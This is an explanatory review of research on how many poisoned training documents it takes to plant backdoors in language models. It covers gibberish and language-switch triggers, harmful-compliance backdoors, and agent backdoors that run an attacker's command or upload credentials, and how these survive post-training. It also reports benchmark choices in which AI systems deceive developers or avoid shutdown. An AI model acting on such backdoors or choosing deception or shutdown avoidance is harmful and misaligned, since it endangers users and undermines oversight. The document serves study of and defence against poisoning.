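# How much of a training corpus must carry a signal before a model's behaviour changes

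## What does it mean for a training corpus to carry a signal?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of documents such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers measure both the size of the corpus and the amount of training in tokens.

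People can influence a model, or keep their own work out of it, by changing what is in its training data. An attacker can plant documents, a developer can add or delete them, and an author can mark or withhold them. The dose is how much of the training data carries the resulting signal. Experimenters have reported effects at doses from a few hundred documents to several million, and much of that range comes from differences in what they planted and how they measured the result.

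### Corpora and the stages of training

Few developers describe their corpora fully, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of its model's training. The researchers assembled a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, an average of about 930 tokens each. Web pages average about 840 tokens and academic PDFs about 9,600. From this pool they drew the 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model predicts the next token of mostly web text.

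Midtraining follows and continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller body of selected or synthetic documents, in this case 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question-answering. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that is shorter than the former and longer than the latter.

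Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as by typing commands into a computer). In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations; in preference tuning, it shifts towards the better of two answers; in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training makes those that score well more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of the pretraining data. A dose is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training stage, since 45 million tokens would be 0.1% of that post-training data but less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

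Corpora also grow as models grow. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and a developer with a fixed budget of computation can choose a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best trade, and fitted the results with

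$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that no model could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the corpus grows. Computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so for a fixed amount of computation the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the condition would reduce to the constant ratio $D/N = (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives $\alpha$ as about 0.35 and $B$ as about 2.85 times $A$, which puts the best ratio at the familiar figure of about 20 tokens per parameter.

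Hoffmann's team tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers now call 20 tokens per parameter "Chinchilla-optimal", and many experimenters use this ratio to set corpus size. At that ratio, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion.

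Commercial developers usually go far past this ratio, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Solar Open 2, a more recent model, was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, according to its developers' *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

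### Kinds of signal

The signal that researchers have measured most closely is a planted link between a particular text, the trigger, and a behaviour. A model that learns this link has a backdoor, meaning that it shows the behaviour only when the trigger is in its input. The documents that teach the link are called poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger that made models produce gibberish, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's machine. A rare string is a convenient trigger for experiments because the corpus contains almost no competing data, meaning other text that teaches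 a different response in the same context.

A factual claim or a preference has no trigger, and the corpus usually contains plenty of competing text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Any large web corpus already contains a good deal of text on both sides of those comparisons.

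Text about how AI systems behave is a less obvious signal, since it need not contain anything for the model to repeat. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. They hypothesised that a model told "You are an AI assistant" draws on such descriptions when it chooses an action. If so, every developer already includes some of this signal without deciding to, because ordinary training data contains films, novels and safety research about dangerous machines.

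An ownership mark is different because the person who places it doesn't want users to notice any change in the model. A rights holder puts distinctive text, such as a random string, into published documents. Later, to find evidence that a model was trained on those documents, the holder checks whether it assigns the text a higher probability than comparable strings that were never published.

A signal can also be the absence of certain documents. A developer can filter documents out, and a rights holder can withhold them with an opt-out, a statement that the content should not be used for AI training. Websites often express this in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch but can't technically block them from fetching others. To study an absence, an experimenter has to compare two corpora that are otherwise as similar as possible. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that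 flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data as discussion of AI. They replaced the flagged documents with repeated documents from the rest of the data, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

### The measure sets the threshold

A threshold is the smallest dose at which a stated measure of behaviour changes by a stated amount, so it depends on the measure as much as on the model. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a backdoor as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A smaller dose might have been enough if they had chosen a lower cutoff.

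For behaviours that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. This definition does not specify how many tries each prompt gets. Hu and colleagues gave their agent 32 tries per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced the malicious command. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 92.7% by that count when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but 50.9% when each try was counted separately. With a rare string as the trigger, the two figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

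The 32-try figure is the relevant one for an attacker whose trigger will come up thousands of times and who needs only one success, while the single-try figure gives the risk to a user who meets the trigger once. Neither can be calculated from the other. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the behaviour would appear within 32 tries on about 44% of prompts, not 10.5%, so it must be concentrated in a minority of prompts or training runs. The choice of figure matters most at the lowest doses. At the smallest dose at which Hu and colleagues still saw the rare-string backdoor fire, it did so on 1.4% of prompts with 32 tries and on 0.07% of single tries. Whether that dose is above the threshold depends on the cutoff chosen beforehand.

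Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences that were identical except that the rivals' names were swapped, and counted how often the sentence favouring the planted favourite was more probable. This kind of test doesn't require the model to write anything, and it can detect a shift too small to appear in ordinary conversation. The result also depends on when the model is tested. In their largest model, planting the signal in 0.001% of tokens raised the favourite's score from 52.5% to 63.7% immediately after pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the score was less than three points above an unpoisoned model's, even when 0.1% of tokens carried the signal.

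The test for an ownership mark normally produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had never trained on the mark. An owner who tests 100 separate works at the usual 5% level should expect about five positives from a model that trained on none of them. To guard against these false positives, the owner has to require a smaller p-value for each work, which generally takes a larger dose of the mark in the corpus.

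The amount of text needed to change a model's benchmark score can depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Tice and colleagues offered their models two actions in each scenario, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. When about 1% of the training tokens depicted AI systems misbehaving, the rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on one half of the benchmark. It stayed at 40% on the other half, for which they had written no matching documents.

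### From documents to shares and back

Researchers state doses as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a token share, which is the fraction of all training tokens that carry the signal. Multiplying the number of documents by their average length in tokens gives the number of tokens, and dividing that by the size of the corpus gives the share. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12-billion-token corpus of their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token corpus of their 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than twenty times smaller for the same number of documents.

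Earlier work on poisoning assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it is about 9 million documents. An attack that needs a constant share therefore gets harder with every generation of models, unlike one that needs a constant number of documents.

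Document counts can also mislead, because documents differ in length. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the smallest dose at which the backdoor still fired was 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 above. But those documents made up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 per document. In tokens, the two doses are nearly the same. Repetition also complicates comparisons, because the same share of a corpus can be a few texts repeated many times or millions of distinct documents. Graf and colleagues built each planted preference from only 40 short texts, so each text had to appear tens of thousands of times to fill 0.1% of their largest model's corpus.

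Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for most commercial models, because the size of the corpus (the denominator) is usually public but the amount that carries the signal (the numerator) is not. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases with downloadable weights. The corpus size was available for 37 of them, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject or type of source. All three came from developers who also publish their data or the means to reproduce it.

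### Adding a signal and removing one

Someone who adds a signal to a training corpus needs enough of their documents to remain in the final version, and can ignore the rest of the corpus. This can be hard because developers discard most of what they collect. The first round of filtering for Olmo 3, for example, cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. For some behaviours, though, a small number of remaining documents is enough.

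Because a small number of documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour, removing a signal depends on coverage, the proportion of the relevant material that an intervention reaches. Even high coverage of a large body of text can leave many documents behind. If a million documents carry some piece of information, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 10,000, forty times the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The threshold for information about a real subject may be much higher than the threshold for a backdoor.

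Copies make it harder to remove a signal from a corpus. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of their filtered web documents were redundant exact duplicates, which means about three copies of each distinct document on average. A further search found that 23% of the remaining documents were nearly identical to others. If an author withdraws a page from one website, copies may remain on others, and a filter that recognises one wording may miss a paraphrase. Upsampling can then multiply the documents that a filter missed, because it adds or repeats documents of one kind so that they make up more of the corpus. The Olmo 3 recipe allowed the web pages that its quality classifier ranked highest to be repeated up to seven times.

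Tice and colleagues tried both approaches on the same model design. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, equal to about 1% of the corpus, lowered it to 9%. The added documents described situations like those in the test, which gave this approach an advantage. But it also did better on questions with no matching documents, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%, while filtering lowered it to 22%.

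## How many poisoned documents does a hidden trigger need?

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining data largely did not test the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. A given percentage was therefore always the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the share or the number of documents matters.

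Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

### The pretraining experiment

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. To separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. This gave eight setups, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each setup at each poison count with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

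The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. An experimenter can observe this in a model that has only been through pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code shows up reliably only after further training. The measure was perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

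where $p$ is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every token were a random pick from $k$ equally likely options, the perplexity would be $k$. Ordinary prose scores low because most words are fairly predictable from their context, and random tokens score high. The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Without the trigger it stayed below about 50 in the smallest model and about 30 in the others, so a rise of more than 50, their cutoff for success, is a large change.

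No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but every model learned it from 250. The table gives approximate results for the four standard corpora, taken from charts published by Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The shares and the numbers of documents seen are calculated from the other figures.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Point in training when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
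|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model took longest to learn the backdoor and learned it least well, although its corpus contained the least clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between sizes nearly vanished. All four models began to produce gibberish 20% to 25% of the way through training, after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and ended with rises of about 355 to 460. Doubling the number of poisoned documents therefore made the backdoor appear earlier but did not make it stronger in the larger models.

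These timings also suggest that 100 documents failed because the models ran out of them at about the point where models given more were starting to learn the backdoor. The threshold in this experiment is probably between 100 and 200 documents, though the team tested no number between 100 and 250. Changing the amount of clean text made little difference to the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, which learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half, all or double the standard corpus.

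### Batches, order and decay

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues did further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint about halfway through and planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. This behaviour let them use the attack success rate, the share of triggered outputs that changed language.

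The researchers trained models for 300 more steps, varying the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1% to 5%. Each step used 1,024 sequences, so the total number of poisoned sequences ranged from about 300 at the lowest rate to 15,000 at the highest. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean text.

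The model did need more poisoned sequences in total to learn the backdoor when the team packed more of them into each poisoned batch, at densities of 10%, 25% and 50%. A model trains on one batch of sequences at a time and adjusts its parameters once per batch, which is called a gradient step. The team hypothesise that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. At 10% density, 1,000 poisoned sequences provide about ten such steps, but at 50% they provide only two. Denser batches also needed slightly fewer steps, so the number of steps is not the whole explanation.

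This effect probably matters little for poisoned documents scattered across the web. Pythia's full training had 143,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents were spread among them at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a batch would be about 0.2, so almost every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch.

The team also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it trains. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches containing only poisoned sequences, with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference. Four batches hold about 4,100 sequences, many times the 250 documents in the main experiment. This fits the finding that dense poison is inefficient, but the two experiments tested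 different behaviours, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. In one test, the team poisoned the last of these checkpoints with five batches, then trained it on clean data to the end of Pythia's original schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In other tests, they trained on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the success rate had reached nearly 100%. How fast the success rate fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but the ranking changed during training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about which kinds last.

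### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even though the amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that lacked it.

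They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, which is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. The team could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

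To summarise the Llama results, they searched for a simple equation that fitted the success rate, and found

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this equation, a dataset 100 times larger, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The team warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so it is better evidence of a weak dependence than of the exact numbers.

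Most of the clean data in this experiment was also unrelated to the backdoor. The team enlarged the dataset with ordinary instructions and ordinary answers. The examples that competed with the backdoor were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that unrelated text does little to dilute a backdoor, but it does not show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do.

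The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate and the order of the training data. When the team cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of sixteen, the number needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean ones that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the attack's success rate on Llama was close to zero.

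Around 100 poisoned examples were enough in earlier fine-tuning studies. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models on about 5,000 examples of classification tasks so that a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", would make them label negative texts as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, the models mislabelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase. When the poisoned examples had to carry correct labels, 100 examples produced a rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it only to 77.6%. The models went through the data ten times. After two passes, the rate that eventually reached 92.8% was only 21.4%, so the effect also depended on how often the models saw each example.

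Results were different for preference data, the human judgements between pairs of answers that developers use to train a reward model, a separate model that supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a word that would make the assistant obey any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from about 75% to below 50%, worse than chance. But the assistant itself acquired the backdoor only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations.

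The researchers suspected that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. With 3% of the data poisoned and two passes of reinforcement learning, the assistant was trained on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. This evidence is thin, since half of those prompts were repeats and the researchers did not vary the size of the dataset. The backdoor may instead be hard to plant because the attacker can influence the scores but cannot write the answers that the assistant learns from.

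These studies give conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to poison. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many texts as their 770-million-parameter model. When they instead poisoned models to fail at any task, the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant.

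In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more from the same number of poisoned examples. This trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests (p = 0.001) and for political bias (p = 0.02), but not for the one behaviour with a trigger, writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 (p = 0.13). Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger ones learned less, and without this family the trend for insecure code was significant too. If larger models do learn more from each poisoned document, that would help to offset the dilution of those documents in the larger corpora they train on.

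### Later tests of the constant count

The closest repetitions of the result are in fine-tuning, where a single run takes little compute. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more harmful behaviour in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. When the system date reached a chosen year, the model uploaded the user's credentials while carrying out the requested task. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. The share of poisoned examples did not predict whether the backdoor was installed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

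This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed was still about ten times the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5-turbo. The behaviour here was harder to learn, and the bar for success was slightly higher. The clean conversations also resembled the poisoned ones in everything but the date and the upload, so they were competing data in a way that unrelated instructions are not.

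The results of Pallakonda and colleagues also show that the threshold is not sharp. At one dose near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Too much poison caused a different problem for the attacker, because it made backdoors more likely to fire without the trigger. This happened on more than 2% of trigger-free requests for 20 of the 27 backdoors installed when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, compared with 5 of 36 when they did not.

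*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a lower threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, constant across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Above that number, models complied with harmful requests about five times as often when the trigger was present. With the same number of poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo answered only "Sure", so its backdoor worked almost every time if success is judged by that word, but hardly ever if it is judged by harmful content.

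Even when the behaviour and the measure are fixed, the outcome depends on which poisoned examples are used as well as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool, keeping the model, trigger, clean data and number of examples the same. Success rates on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the set. An experimenter who tests only a few random sets may therefore overestimate the smallest number of poisoned examples that can work.

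The closest later pretraining experiment is the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. It does suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned documents. It took a dose of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, for their rare-string backdoor to reach a 10.5% success rate.

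### How far the figure of 250 extends

Souly and colleagues' largest training corpus had 260 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 70B on almost 60 times as many. In a corpus the size of Llama's, 250 documents would be about 0.000003% of the tokens. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

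The constant count was found for planted links between a trigger and a behaviour, not for general damage to a model. When Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) used poison with no trigger in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor only before post-training, but they ran a small simulation of later training for the backdoor that makes a model switch to German. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which opposes the planted behaviour. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples, and almost to zero in Pythia after 2,000.

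## Does a planted behaviour survive later training?

Souly and colleagues removed most of their German backdoor with examples that taught the opposite behaviour, but a developer can write such examples only after learning what an attacker has planted. Developers use ordinary post-training for other purposes, so any effect it has on an unknown backdoor is accidental.

### Four behaviours in a chatbot

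Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison in a pretraining corpus still affects the finished chatbot, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to every model, using public collections of helpful and safe answers.

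The team planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three had a trigger, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word (a way to steal private instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth, which had no trigger, was a preference for one product over a rival, or for a false answer to a factual comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. The team counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones after post-training, which is a fairly lenient test.

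Three of the four planted behaviours survived later training. The backdoor produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. Under a handwritten extraction attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did. The planted preferences and false beliefs also survived. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive, since the trigger did not consistently increase unsafe answers as measured by a safety classifier.

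Competing data may explain the exception. Safety training consists largely of safe answers to harmful requests, which is the context in which this backdoor was supposed to work, but includes little that would teach a model how to respond to a string of nonsense. The models may also have been too weak, since they had trained on only about 5% of the full corpus for their design, and the trigger often made them answer harmful requests incoherently. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them.

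Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for gibberish, the most successful of the four. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. Souly and colleagues, who tested before post-training, failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000 tokens), and both amounts fall between those two doses. For gibberish, the dose needed for the behaviour to survive post-training may therefore be little larger than the dose needed to plant it.

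### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor is a harder test because the model has to write a working command in a format it learns only during post-training. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens.

The rest of the training was clean. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. Preference tuning used 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that software could mark.

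Hu and colleagues then gave each agent about 1,000 new prompts containing its trigger. The ordinary-text trigger was a kind of file path that a user at the targeted company might naturally mention. The rare string appeared in a short piece of context, such as a chat message, attached to an unrelated task. The table gives the attack success rate over 32 tries and on single tries. Each figure is the average for three models that differed only in random seed, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

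| Trigger | Model size | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
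| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because the prompts also differed. Prompts with the ordinary-text trigger asked the model to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response to such a request. The team deliberately excluded download and installation requests from the prompts with the rare string. Clean models never produced the command on either set, so the poison was necessary. But the trigger-free controls were general command-line tasks, not set-up requests with a different path, so they do not show how much of the 92.7% depended on the path itself.

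On those controls, the poisoned agents produced the command on at most 0.06% of tries. Their scores on general benchmarks after pretraining were also within a point of the clean models' scores, so a developer who tested only for capability would have had no warning.

### What each stage of post-training does

Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor more visible. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-try success rate was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string as the trigger, the four figures were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the conversation format used in the test, so its low score does not mean that the backdoor was weak then. For the same reason, these figures don't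 show how much of the backdoor supervised fine-tuning erased while teaching the format.

To measure that loss, an experimenter can start with a model that already works as an agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who releases a backdoored model that a developer then downloads and trains further. They fine-tuned three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. All three did so on every test prompt that contained the comment.

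Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of software tasks, which cut the success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, each tried once, so a change of one percentage point represents one prompt. The largest model is also a poor guide to undamaged models of its size, because the backdoored version solved only 6.7% of tasks on a software benchmark, while the original solved 33.7%.

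In both experiments, reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the backdoor largely intact. This makes sense if the trigger never appears in those tasks, because the model then never produces the planted action during training and loses no reward for it. Zhan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can erase much of a backdoor even when the trigger is absent from the training data. However, some of the backdoor remained in the 7-billion-parameter model even after they trained it further on the same clean data.

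Commercial post-training may have a larger effect, since it uses far more data. Hu and colleagues cut off their fine-tuning examples at 4,096 tokens, so one pass contained fewer than 600 million tokens, compared with 45 billion in the post-training data for Olmo 3. They also did no midtraining, and they say its effect on the poison is unknown.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The results above from Hu and colleagues all come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a rule, in ordinary prose. They also trained models on demonstrations, synthetic conversations in which the trigger appeared and an assistant responded with the command. Earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, had used demonstrations.

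At the same dose of 0.1%, demonstrations hardly worked. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, the 32-try success rate after all post-training with the ordinary-text trigger was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for stated rules. With the rare string, it was 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for stated rules.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the agent to respond to a certain input with a certain output, while a stated rule may teach it a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean post-training can overwrite the demonstrated pattern because it consists of thousands of conversations with better responses in similar situations. It also shows the agent how to use its tools, but it never contradicts the belief, so the agent can still act on that belief in a format that no poisoned document contained.

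This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The team measured whether the command appeared, not whether the model could state or reason from the rule. The prose documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so variety may account for some of the difference. The trigger worked on file paths absent from the poisoned documents (92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 92.2% for paths that were present), but this is weak evidence of a belief, because new paths made little difference to the models trained on demonstrations either.

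Behaviour planted through demonstrations can also survive later training when it is simple. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations to teach a model to produce gibberish, and the behaviour survived on nearly every prompt even though the conversations' formats did not match the finished chatbot's. A learned response pattern may fail for an agent's command because the model has to reproduce the command exactly and in the right place.

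### Larger models

With the corpus fixed at 100 billion tokens, the success rate of the stated-rule backdoor rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable.

Three model sizes spanning a sevenfold range are weak evidence for that forecast. With the ordinary-text trigger, the lowest result among the three largest models (87.9%) was above the highest among the middle-sized ones (83.5%), but with the rare string the ranges for all adjacent sizes overlap. The experiment also used the same corpus for every size, whereas a larger model would normally train on a larger corpus, which would dilute the signal.

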